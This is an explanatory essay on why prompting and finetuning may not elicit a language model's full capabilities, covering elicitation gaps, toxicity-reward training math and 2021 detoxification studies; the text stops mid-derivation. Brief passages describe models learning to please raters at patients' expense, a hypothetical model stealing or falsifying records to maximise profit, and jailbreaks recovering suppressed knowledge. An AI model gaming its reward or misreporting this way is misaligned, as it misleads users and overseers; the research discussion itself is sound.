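# Why prompt engineering and finetuning may fail to elicit the full capabilities of language models

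## What it means for a model to have an ability it does not show

A large language model produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then usually adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions rather than continue whatever text it receives. They do this mainly through prompt engineering, which changes the text that goes into the model, and finetuning, which changes the model itself through further training. Either method can greatly raise a model's score on a task, but the higher score doesn't show how much further a better method could have raised it. One argument is that ordinary prompting and finetuning miss much of what a model can do, especially when the finetuning targets a single fixed measure such as a toxicity score. Testing this argument first requires defining what it means for a model to have an ability that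 nobody has yet seen it use.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes the core of a language model as a function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Other software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the list and runs the function again. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, often billions, that determine what the function computes) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a document. A model with only this training is a base model.

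Suppose someone types, "My left calf has been swollen and sore since yesterday's flight. What should I do?" Sentences like these appear on web forums, so a base model may well continue the post ("I'm 34 and otherwise healthy") or reply with a stranger's advice to stretch. It may also give a sound answer, because its training text includes medical references, which warn that such swelling can mean a blood clot and needs a doctor the same day. A model tuned as an assistant would normally start with that warning. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) also use medical advice as their illustration in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They point out that GPT-3, the base model OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on far more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with debunked research and uninformed social media posts.

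A user can change which continuations are likely without changing the model's weights. If the prompt presents the question as part of a hospital's advice column and begins the physician's reply, the model is unlikely to continue with forum chatter. Placing a few solved examples before the question, called few-shot prompting, has a similar effect.

Finetuning changes which outputs are likely for every later user. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the two kinds of finetuning that OpenAI used to make InstructGPT, an early and influential case. The team hired 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. This is supervised finetuning, which is still next-token prediction, but on better text. Contractors then compared several outputs for the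 same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. In the last step, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to favour answers with higher scores. The comparisons, the reward model and this last step make up reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

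Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion, probably not because the small model knew more. At equal size, contractors preferred the tuned model 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt, so prompting closed some of the gap but left much of it. They also found that GPT-3 could do tasks such as summarising code, but needed more careful prompting. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) made the same observation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* about the base version of GPT-4, which was good at writing text like its training data but did not readily follow instructions.

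### Capability as a maximum

Harding and Sharadin borrow the distinction between competence and performance from linguistics. A man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries will make mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the skill. The prompt, the rule for picking tokens and the rest of the software around the weights can affect a language model's performance in the same way. A low score under one such setup therefore doesn't settle whether the model has the competence.

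Under Bowman and colleagues' working definition, a system is capable of a task if "some small-to-moderate intervention" makes it perform well, such as finetuning or few-shot prompting with a moderate amount of good data. The reasoning is that an intervention this limited could not have supplied most of the skill and knowledge itself. They use "misaligned" in a narrower sense than usual, for a system that passes this test but still does badly on a plain prompt.

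One can write the definition as a formula. Let *S*(*M*, *T*, *e*) be the score of model *M* on task *T* when a tester uses elicitation method *e*, and let *E* be the set of methods that the tester permits. Capability is the highest score over the set, and the elicitation gap is that maximum minus the score that the tester saw with the method actually in use, *e*₀:

$$C_E(M,T)=\max_{e\in E}S(M,T,e)$$

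$$G_E(M,T)=C_E(M,T)-S(M,T,e_0)$$

Here are invented scores for a base model on 100 symptom questions. Each row adds one method to the set, and *e*₀ is the plain prompt in every row.

| Method added to the set | Score | Capability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 41 | 41 | 0 |
| Better prompt | 58 | 58 | 17 |
| Light finetuning on 200 good answers | 72 | 72 | 31 |
| Long training on 50,000 physicians' answers | 93 | 93 | 52 |

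The starting model is the same in every row, but its "capability" more than doubles because the tester's list got longer. A capability figure therefore means little without the list used to produce it.

Testers are also limited to methods that somebody has thought of, so their highest score is a lower bound on what the permitted kinds of method could reach. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have brought out latent abilities in models, sometimes long after release. But the highest score can also overstate a model's ability, because the best result from fifty prompts on a short test is partly due to luck. A careful tester therefore picks the best prompt on one set of questions and scores it on another.

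### Where elicitation turns into teaching

The 93 in the last row of the table is hard to interpret, because fifty thousand physicians' answers contain a lot of medicine and may have taught the model much of what it needed to reach that score. One could check by giving the same training to a second model that had never seen a medical text. If the 200 answers lift the first model to 72 but leave the second at 20, they mostly elicited knowledge the first model already had. The 50,000 answers mostly taught new knowledge if they bring both models to 93. As *E* allows more training, the maximum depends more on what the data can teach and the network can learn, and less on what the original model could do.

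Prompts can do the same on a small scale. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but nobody would take it as evidence that the model can add. Yet prompts that supply the answers would count under a definition that requires only that the model reliably succeed under some conditions. They think most practitioners work with this definition. They propose varying the question to check the model's answers, which should change when 23 becomes 24 but stay the same when the sum is reworded. Outputs that fail such checks don't count as evidence of the ability.

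*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) counts training as elicitation if the model could already produce the behaviour within a finite budget of sampling, search and training, whatever the training method is called. The limit is needed because a language model gives some probability to a vast number of token sequences, including nonsense. If a correct answer comes up once in 200 samples, someone who asks once will almost certainly miss it, but someone who draws 500 samples has about a 92% chance of seeing it at least once. (Researchers report such results as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct.) Training that makes such an answer common is elicitation by this definition, however much it raises the ordinary score. Li and Liu concede that there is no unique way to estimate what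 is within reach, and that a bigger budget moves the boundary between elicitation and creation.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the size of the push instead. Their quantity, excess description length or EDL, comes from the training record:

$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

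The first term sums the model's loss ℓ, in bits, on each correct answer *y* just before it trained on that answer. The second is the total loss the finished model would have on *n* new examples. The difference estimates how much the model learned from the data that also helps on new examples. It is near zero for random labels, since memorising them helps with nothing else. A large improvement points to elicitation if the model needed few bits to achieve it, and to teaching if it needed many. A single example can be enough if the model could already answer as a forum user or as a physician and only needed to be shown which one the tester wanted.

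The experiments so far fit this account. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model multiplication beforehand cut the information it later needed for a related task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, found that a few bits from one example were often enough to elicit a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counted trained weights instead of bits. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights, too few to store the contents of a medical textbook, recovered up to half of the gap between a base model and its fully finetuned version, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

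They can hold a habit of answering in the expected format, though, which may account for some of the recovered gap. Donoway and colleagues warn that models learn format early and quickly, and advise scoring only the answer tokens. Their analysis covers only supervised finetuning and leaves reinforcement learning for later work. The plain-prompt score cannot replace any of these measurements, because a model with a latent ability and a model without it can get the same score.

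*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model has a capability only if its average score over many questions and prompt wordings stays clearly above a baseline. The ability is latent if prompting or steering (pushing the network's internal activity in a chosen direction) brings it out, and absent if the model needs training. A model that did well only after light finetuning would therefore lack the ability under this definition but have it under Bowman and colleagues'. A ban on all training looks too strict, given how much retraining a hundred weights can do. The model's maximum score over a stated set of methods, with a limit on how much training the set allows, seems a better measure, even if nobody can say exactly where the limit belongs.

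### What a toxicity score measures

The light finetuning in the table aimed at good answers. Developers can also finetune a model to change one measured property of its text, often toxicity, whatever the task. A widely used toxicity scorer is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google unit, built with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team. To build such a scorer, researchers collect online comments, ask people whether each one is rude, hateful or threatening, and train a classifier to predict their answers. One public competition that Jigsaw describes used about two million comments. The classifier gives any new text a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely a reader is to find it toxic. Perspective's last day of service will be December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws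 lessons from the closure for evaluating language models.

The raters judge tone and hostility and aren't asked whether a comment is true. So a friendly reply that tells our traveller to rest the leg and wait a week would get a toxicity score close to 0.

To train against the score, a developer can set the reward *R* for an answer to 1 minus its toxicity and let reinforcement learning raise the average reward, usually with a penalty for straying from the base model. Li and Liu give the distribution of answers that is optimal under such a penalty. For two answers *a* and *b* to the same prompt it implies

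$$\frac{q^*(a)}{q^*(b)}=\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}\exp\left(\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

where *p*₀ is an answer's probability under the base model, *q*\* its probability after training, and β the strength of the penalty. If two answers earn equal reward, the exponential equals 1 and their odds stay where the base model had them.

Suppose half of a base model's answers are polite, with toxicity 0.02, and half are rude, with toxicity 0.82, and 20% of the answers in each half are medically correct. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a rude answer by *e*⁻⁴, or about 0.018. Rude answers fall from 50% of the total to under 2%, and correct answers stay at 20%. If the rude half had contained more of the correct answers, the same training would have reduced toxicity just as much but made the model less accurate.

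The formula describes an ideal end point. Real training changes weights that serve many purposes at once, so training a model's tone can also improve or harm its other abilities, and only experiments can show how much. The classifiers are also flawed, even at detecting rudeness.

### Unused, suppressed or damaged

Suppose a developer finetunes the symptom model to lower its toxicity. Before this training, the model scored 41 on the plain prompt and 72 at best with the permitted set of methods, which went no further than light finetuning. If it still scores 41 and 72 afterward, the ability was left unused. The model is no longer rude, but ordinary users still don't see the other 31 points. If the plain score drops to 15, perhaps because the model now declines every medical question, but a better prompt or light finetuning still raises it to 72, training has suppressed the ability, which remains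 recoverable. If the plain score drops to 15 and nothing in the permitted set raises it above 30, training has damaged the ability.

Jailbreak prompts, which Harding and Sharadin cite, are evidence of suppression. They get a model finetuned for harmlessness to answer requests it would normally refuse, and the answers would be worthless if finetuning had removed the knowledge. In the EDL framework, damage corresponds to a negative expected value, which means that training has made the model worse at predicting new examples. Donoway and colleagues mention training far past the sensible stopping point as one cause.

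When a model's score drops, it is often unclear at first whether the model has lost an ability or just stopped showing it. After RLHF, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax", and they removed most of it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the RLHF updates. This shows how to avoid the loss, but not what happened to the model that had it. A model trained to write full, conversational replies may fail a short-answer test even though it can still read as well as before, or it may read worse. To find out, someone has to try to recover the old score with a new prompt or a little finetuning. If the score recovers, the ability was only suppressed. If it doesn't, the evidence that the ability is gone is weaker, because another prompt or another hundred examples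 might have worked.

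## The argument that a fixed metric leaves abilities unused

The argument developed in 2020 and 2021 around GPT-3, which most people could use only by writing prompts. They soon found that a small change to a prompt could turn a useless answer into a good one. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that the difficulty of writing good prompts would eventually limit how much value people could get from language models. He thought GPT-3's lack of ability was the bigger obstacle at the time, but developers knew how to increase ability by training larger models on more text. They had no comparable method for turning a task into a prompt that the model would likely continue by doing the task well.

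Wentworth separates the two obstacles by asking whether better prediction would fix a failure. Suppose GPT-3 gets a long multiplication wrong in what looks like a textbook's answer key. A perfect predictor of human text would give the right product, so GPT-3's mistake shows a lack of ability. But if a perfect predictor were given the forum post about the swollen calf, it would reproduce what forum users reply, including advice to stretch. Better prediction would only make the bad advice more realistic, so the problem here is what the user has asked the model to predict.

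### Health advice from GPT-3

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposes a research programme on this problem, starting with the example of health advice. GPT-3 seemed to Cotra "smart enough" to give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook, but when given an ordinary prompt, it improvised an answer as one of those strangers might. She wanted to know how people who understand less about illness than the model does could train it to give the best health advice it can, and how they could tell that they had succeeded.

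Her evidence for the hidden ability is weak. She says certain prompts gave "suggestive evidence" that GPT-3 could use its medical knowledge, but she reports no measurements. The example is also dated, since a current assistant will normally tell the traveller to see a doctor that day. But her second question remains open, because a patient who gets sound advice still can't tell whether the model could have given better advice.

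A model that learns to imitate human writing could still acquire abilities that the individual writers lack. One reason is breadth, since no single person can write competently in as many languages or on as many subjects as everyone who wrote the training text combined. Another reason is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A case report, for example, might list a patient's symptoms and then give the result of a scan. The physician who wrote the report copied the result from the radiology department, but the model has to predict it from the symptoms, and training rewards any pattern in the data that helps. These reasons don't show that GPT-3 had learned to diagnose anything, only that its training did not cap it at the level of a typical author.

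Cotra calls a model "narrowly superhuman" if it has the potential to do one task better than some particular group of people, such as paid online workers. She is most interested in "fuzzy" tasks, like giving advice, summarising or telling stories, for which nobody can write down a rule that scores an answer. She contrasts these with Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero trained on whether it won or lost, a signal that stays correct however well the program plays. Enough training on that signal can bring out all the playing strength the network is capable of. Health advice has no such signal, so a developer has to choose something else to measure.

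### What Cotra says about avoiding bad behaviour

Cotra responds to the objection "Why not just stick with getting models not to do bad things?" Her examples are getting models never to lie, never to use racist slurs and never to confidently misclassify something. She values this work and would like to see more of it, but doesn't think it deserves priority. She argues that most of it does not help with tasks that people find hard to supervise, and that the most instructive problems may appear only when someone tries to get excellent performance out of a model. She also doubts that reliability work is more neglected than work on hard-to-supervise tasks. Academic research on reliability was already much larger than research on alignment, and companies need reliable products before they can sell them, whereas they can avoid hard-to-judge tasks by choosing fields with good experts or automatic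 scores. Finally, reliability appeals to people with many different motives, which she thinks would make it harder to build a research community focused on the long-term risks of AI.

These are reasons for directing research effort one way or another, but they don't establish that a model trained to avoid slurs keeps an unused ability to give medical advice. Cotra's section of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals contrasts human feedback with "simple metrics" such as quarterly profits, and doesn't rely on an example about offensive language. Cotra warns that a powerful model would maximise the number by stealing money or falsifying the records. A toxicity score is also a simple metric, but the worry here is the much milder one that the model might do exactly what the developer asked and still give mediocre advice. A short calculation can show whether that follows from the training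 method, at least in an idealised case.

### What a toxicity reward does to equally polite answers

As before, *p*₀(*a*) is the base model's probability of giving answer *a*, and β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the base model. The developer is looking for the distribution *q* that maximises

$$J(q)=\sum_a q(a)R(a)-\beta\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and it equals zero when the two are the same. To find the maximum, define a new distribution by multiplying each base probability by exp(*R*/β) and dividing by whatever number *Z* makes the results add up to 1:

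$$q^*(a)=\frac{p_0(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a p_0(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives log *p*₀(*a*) = log *q*\*(*a*) − *R*(*a*)/β + log *Z*. Substituting this into *J* makes the reward terms cancel, which leaves

$$J(q)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{q^*(a)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on which *q* the developer picks. The second subtracts a divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *q*\*. So *q*\* is the best distribution available, and the ratio of its values for two answers is the one that Li and Liu's result implies.

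Now suppose the reward depends only on toxicity, so that a toxic answer gets −1 and any other answer gets 0, and β is 0.1. Of the base model's answers to a medical question, 5% are at an expert's level, 75% are average and 20% are toxic.

| Answer | Before training | Reward | exp(*R*/β) | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5% | 0 | 1 | 6.25% |
| Average | 75% | 0 | 1 | 93.75% |
| Toxic | 20% | −1 | 0.000045 | about 0.001% |

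By the developer's measure, this result is almost perfect, since a toxic answer now appears about once in 88,000 tries. Expert answers have become slightly more common, but only because expert and average answers split the toxic answers' old share in proportion to their own shares. There is still one expert answer for every fifteen average ones, as there was before training. More training against the same score can't help, because even with no toxic answers, the expert share would still be 5/80, or 6.25%.

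If an expert answer earned a reward of 1, an average one 0 and a toxic one −1, the same formula with the same β would make more than 99.9% of the answers expert. So in this example the ability goes unused because of the choice of reward, not because of finetuning itself. But to use this reward, the developer needs some way to tell an expert answer from an average one.

The calculation also depends on the assumption that the 5% reflects an ability. A model that picked at random from twenty possible answers would be right 5% of the time without any medical knowledge, and the table would look the same. To tell the two cases apart, a tester would have to vary the symptoms and check the answers, much as Harding and Sharadin propose for sums.

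### When the metric is not quite neutral

Real toxicity scores seldom give two different texts exactly the same number. An expert's answer may be more carefully worded than an average one and score a little lower. Or it may contain a blunt warning that the clot could kill the patient, and score a little higher than a friendly reassurance. Suppose the difference is 0.03 on the scorer's scale from 0 to 1, and training removes practically all the toxic answers as before. The formula then gives these shares of expert answers:

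| Toxicity of expert answers | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 below average answers | 8.3% | 57% |
| Same as average answers | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 0.03 above average answers | 4.7% | 0.3% |

When β is 0.1, the difference hardly matters. With the weaker penalty, a difference too small for any reader to notice either makes expert answers the majority or nearly eliminates them. Training to reduce toxicity can therefore bring out or hide another ability by accident, depending on the direction of the correlation and how strongly the developer optimizes. The developer can't tell which has happened from the toxicity score, because toxicity falls in every case.

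Removing the penalty doesn't help either. Without it, if several answers tie for the highest reward, a model can earn the maximum with any mixture of them, including one bland sentence repeated for every question. A related problem came up in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI. As Cotra describes it, optimising too hard against a reward model led to strange summaries, some repetitive and some offensive, so the team penalised the model for moving too far from the human examples. The penalty kept the text sensible, but it also tied the model's answers more closely to what the starting model was already likely to write.

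Real training also changes weights that serve other purposes, so the formula is best read as describing only which behavior is rewarded. Read that way, the argument is convincing. Training a model on a toxicity score gives a developer no reason to expect better medical advice, and if the advice does improve, something other than the intended target caused it.

### What a prompt can select

If a toxicity reward won't bring out the expert answers, a user might hope to get them by writing a better prompt. A base model's answer depends on what kind of author the prompt suggests. If *k* stands for the kind of author, then

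$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_k P(k\mid\text{prompt})\;P(\text{answer}\mid k,\text{prompt})$$

Suppose forum users give correct advice 40% of the time and physicians 80%, and a vague prompt makes the model equally likely to imitate either. Sampled answers will be correct 60% of the time. A prompt that sets up a hospital's advice column could raise this to 80%. To go higher, the user needs a prompt that suggests a better author than the physicians, and the training text may contain no such author. A prompt can attribute the reply to a vastly superior AI system, but when GPT-3 was trained, the only texts of that sort were people's guesses about what such a system might write.

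The 80% isn't a strict limit, because authors make different mistakes. If 60% of physicians give the right diagnosis and the other 40% scatter over ten wrong ones, software that always picks the most probable diagnosis will be right every time on that question. But when authors share a misconception, such as outdated advice that 60% of them repeat, the software will repeat it every time.

Prompts can also fall short because people write them badly. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) calls the methods then used to direct GPT-3 to specific tasks "extremely limited". It reports that prompts with no solved examples could do better than prompts with several, which would be odd if the examples were teaching the model the task. It argues that GPT-3 had already learned the task in training and that the examples mainly helped to locate it, which a well-written description can sometimes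 do better. It also proposes a "metaprompt", a general text that gets the model to write its own prompt for a given problem.

This finding supports part of the argument, because it is evidence that the usual few-shot prompt missed abilities GPT-3 had. It weakens another part by showing that prompting could still elicit them. A poor score with a standard prompt is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would do with the best prompt, and the argument for a limit on prompting has to rest on the authors the model can imitate.

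### Learning from demonstrators and raters

Supervised finetuning on written demonstrations has a similar problem. It raises the probability of whatever the demonstrators wrote, including their mistakes, so it reliably produces a model that answers about as well as they do. Cotra thinks that demonstrations will not be enough for fuzzy tasks unless developers combine them with something cleverer, and that feedback will probably be necessary as well. People can often recognise a better answer than they could write. In the summarisation experiment, the demonstrations were summaries that Reddit users had attached to their own posts, and after training on people's comparisons the model wrote better ones. This is good evidence that feedback can make a model better than its demonstrators, though Cotra notes that the summaries did not really go beyond what the workers could judge.

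Suppose the raters have no medical training and can't tell the expert answer from a confident average one. They give both the same reward, so under the exponential formula the odds between them stay at 1 to 15, as they did under the toxicity score. The raters' feedback would still be far more useful than a toxicity classifier, because it would remove rude, rambling and obviously foolish answers. But it would be no better at favoring the expert answer over the average one, which is the distinction that matters to the patient.

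Training on ratings can also make the expert answer less likely. Being told to rest the leg is more pleasant than being told to go to hospital tonight. If raters give the reassuring answer a reward only 0.2 higher, then with β at 0.1 the odds against the expert answer grow from 15:1 to about 111:1. The average rating would go up even though the model had learned to sound good at the patient's expense.

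In the discussion of Cotra's post, one researcher thought this problem was so serious that he expected any project that measured its success entirely by human feedback to fail. He compared it to a business owner hiring a lawyer to draft a contract. The lawyer knows the law but not exactly what the owner wants, and the owner can't judge whether the contract provides it. An owner who is also an expert in contract law will usually get a better contract. People have had this problem for centuries without finding a good general solution, and he gave 80% odds that, without a major conceptual advance, nobody would find one for language models that works across subjects.

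Cotra agreed that answers that only look good are a major danger, but she did not think failure was the likely outcome, since few people had yet worked on the problem. She suggests ways to help raters judge answers better. Other models could explain technical terms or find and summarise relevant papers, and a large question could be split into small pieces for many people to answer. To test these methods, she proposes that non-experts use them to train a model and that experts then check the result, a design she calls sandwiching. The experts must take no part in the training, because otherwise the experiment would show only that experts can train the model.

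She concedes the basic point in her section of the call for proposals. Raters who can spot plain theft may approve a set of complicated financial contracts that amounts to theft. If they instead reject every action they don't understand, the model ends up less valuable than it could have been, and developers who train directly on profit may outcompete its developers. For medical advice, that would mean rejecting the expert's answer because the raters couldn't follow it. So the claim that abilities go unused still holds, and if anything the objection extends it from toxicity scores to the method that was supposed to improve on them.

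### Answers that training never samples

Even perfect raters can score only the answers that the model writes during reinforcement learning. Suppose an expert answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and for each question the model writes 64 answers. The chance that at least one of them is an expert answer is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{64}\approx 0.0064$$

or about 0.6%. In more than 99 batches out of 100, the raters have nothing outstanding to reward, and training can only sort the average answers from one another.

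The ideal formula, by contrast, predicts a large improvement. If the reward is 1 for an expert answer and 0 for everything else, and β is 0.1, the expert answer's share should rise from 0.01% to about 69%. But this is the best possible distribution, and a training run that learns from samples may never reach it. This also matters for defining capability, because a developer might run reinforcement learning with flawless feedback, see no improvement and conclude that the model lacks the ability, when the ability just never appeared in the sampled answers.

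There are two ways around this. The first is to train on many different questions and rely on generalisation. Sampling 64 answers to each of 30,000 questions would produce an expert answer to about 190 of them, and if those answers have something in common, such as checking for dangerous causes before common ones, rewarding it may improve the answers to the other questions. The second is to make expert answers more likely before reinforcement learning begins, with a better prompt or a few good demonstrations. If these raise the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a batch of 64 has a 47% chance of including an expert answer.

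The second remedy is close to what developers ordinarily do. OpenAI, for example, trained InstructGPT on demonstrations before using feedback. When the methods are combined this way, their limits don't simply add up, because even mediocre demonstrations can make good answers common enough for feedback to reinforce. But no other step makes up for the limits of the raters' judgement, because everything after sampling depends on it.

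### Whether there is anything to bring out

This argument assumes that the model has usable medical knowledge separate from its tendency to imitate people who lack it. Researchers who discussed Cotra's post disagreed about this. The network might infer what is probably wrong with a patient and then adjust its text to suit an ignorant author, in which case a small intervention could switch off the adjustment and leave the diagnosis. Or it might store many statements that people make about swollen legs, without anything that marks which are true. Trainers would then have to supply the truth from outside to get good advice, so they would be teaching the model rather than eliciting knowledge it already had.

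The researcher who set out the two extremes thought the truth lay between them, but nobody in the exchange had a measurement that would show where. A model with no general way of separating truth from error still has to reproduce some of a competent physician's reasoning to imitate the physician, at least where the reasoning is simple enough to learn. It might then give good advice about blood clots while having only a jumble of claims about back pain. Cotra replied that the work should look for areas where weak performance seems to come mostly from misalignment and only a little from lack of capability, and she acknowledged that both terms are fuzzy.

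I don't see how argument alone could settle this.

The answer probably differs between models and subjects, and the derivation can't provide it because it assumes the 5% of expert answers. It is more useful here to measure how much the model has to learn before it answers well, as Donoway and colleagues later did.

### Whether examples would be enough

A critic of Wentworth raised a different objection, accepting that GPT-3 had hidden abilities but denying that bringing them out was a deep problem. The critic blamed an interface that could only continue text. A company could instead let users submit pairs of inputs and correct outputs, and train the model to produce the right output for a new input. Machine learning researchers had long combined large amounts of unlabelled data with a smaller set of labelled examples, and models routinely applied what they had learned on one task to another.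 The critic thought OpenAI could probably solve the problem with a few months of dedicated work.

Wentworth replied that examples are a poor interface for most of what people want. He argued that good tools already existed for tasks a user can easily express as pairs of inputs and outputs, and that the interesting tasks are the ones a user can't express that way. In software, for example, he said that giving a programmer a written specification and waiting for the finished program tends to work badly, because clients discover what they want only as they see versions of it. The critic answered that this is a problem because each version takes so much work to produce. If a model can write the whole program in moments, the client can read it, change the description and try again.

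The critic was right about much of this. Within two years OpenAI had used examples and comparisons to build InstructGPT, and users no longer had to write every request as the beginning of a document. Trying again also works well for a program, since the client can run it to test it. It works less well for the traveller, who can ask for ten versions of the advice and still not know which to follow. Examples tell a model which task to do, but getting the best possible performance on that task still requires someone who can supply or recognise correct outputs. Cotra chose her cases because the available people may not be able to do either.

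### Looking for the knowledge inside the model

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, commented on a draft of Cotra's post. Cotra describes Yudkowsky's position as "cautious relative optimism" about this kind of work, with more emphasis on understanding how a model reaches its answers, and Hubinger's as broadly similar. Yudkowsky complained that nobody knew where in GPT-3 the medical knowledge was or how to make the model apply it. He was more hopeful about methods that would find the knowledge and use it than about methods that try to change the model's behavior without examining its internals.

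His preference makes sense given the rater problem. If raters approve of both models' answers, their feedback can't distinguish a model that uses its medical knowledge from one that has learned what raters like to read. A method that looked at the network's internal activity might tell them apart, but in 2021 such a method was still mostly a hope. Cotra liked the idea but was very unsure whether it would involve something like neuroscience on the network or training the model to answer questions about its own reasoning.

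A more modest approach is to count visible failures. *More detailed proposal for measuring alignment of current models* suggests giving contractors detailed instructions and asking them how often a model is "obviously not doing as well on the task as it is capable of". Developers could then use the results to compare models. For example, a model might correctly tell one user that a swollen calf after a flight may mean a clot, but tell another user with the same symptoms to stretch. A contractor who sees both conversations can record the second answer as a shortfall without knowing how good the best possible advice would be. The count will probably be too low, because contractors with no medical training will miss the cases in which the model gives the average answer every time.

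## Experiments that reduce toxicity and measure what else changes

Researchers were already making language models less toxic when Cotra wrote about GPT-3's health advice, and in 2021 three teams checked what else this changed. Two found that their models had become much worse at predicting some kinds of harmless text, while the third found almost no loss in performance. The disagreement matters because the argument about unused abilities assumes that such training leaves a model's other abilities roughly where they were.

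### Worse at dialects and minority topics

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) made GPT-2 medium, a small predecessor of GPT-3, less toxic in four ways. One was to finetune it on harmless comments. The other three leave the model's weights alone and intervene while it generates text. Plug and play language models (PPLM) applies a toxicity classifier to the network's internal activity and shifts that activity toward a lower toxicity score. GeDi adjusts each token's probability using a second, smaller model trained on harmless text. Output filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic one.

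The team then measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a given text. For a text of *n* tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ it is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The quantity inside the brackets is the loss per token, so adding 0.7 to the loss roughly doubles the perplexity.

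Perplexity rose sharply on toxic tweets, as the team intended, but it also rose on harmless tweets, by very different amounts. With PPLM it grew by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim". It also rose disproportionately on tweets in African-American English, even though these were equivalents of the White-Aligned tweets and differed mainly in dialect. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times higher on the African-American versions. When the researchers increased the strength of GeDi, the ratio rose to almost 400.

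Crowdworkers who compared continuations of 100 half-finished tweets found every detoxified version of GPT-2 less toxic than the original model. They also found most of the detoxified versions less fluent, and all of these versions strayed from the topic when the prompt was in African-American English.

Xu and colleagues trace the losses to the labels on the training comments. Raters unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for rudeness, and because many toxic comments attack minorities, words for those minorities often appear in toxic text. A classifier trained on such labels treats the dialect and the words as signs of toxicity. The metric therefore favors some good answers over others, and here the bias is large and systematic. Some of the general rise in perplexity probably occurred because the team trained its methods on website comments and tested them on tweets.

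In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind found the same pattern in a model with 1.4 billion weights. They tried PPLM, an output filter, and retraining the model from scratch on web text after removing every document above a chosen Perspective score. They measured toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. The model continues each opening 25 times, and the measure is the share of openings for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5.

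| Method | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

The strictest filter kept 22% of the training documents. The model trained on them predicted ordinary web text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Its loss rose by 0.17 on the least toxic documents and by 0.9 on the most toxic, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.2 and 2.5. The unfiltered model had predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering worsened predictions more for the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted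 best.

Annotators judged the filtered models' text almost as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent as the unfiltered models' text, with differences of at most 4%.

Average loss can miss a great deal as well. Suppose an output filter accepts a text *x* of *n* tokens with probability *c*(*x*), which is never below some small number ε. The filtered model then produces *x* with probability *p*(*x*)*c*(*x*)/*Z*, where *Z* is the overall acceptance rate and so at most 1. It follows that

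$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z}\;\le\;-\frac{1}{n}\ln p(x)+\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

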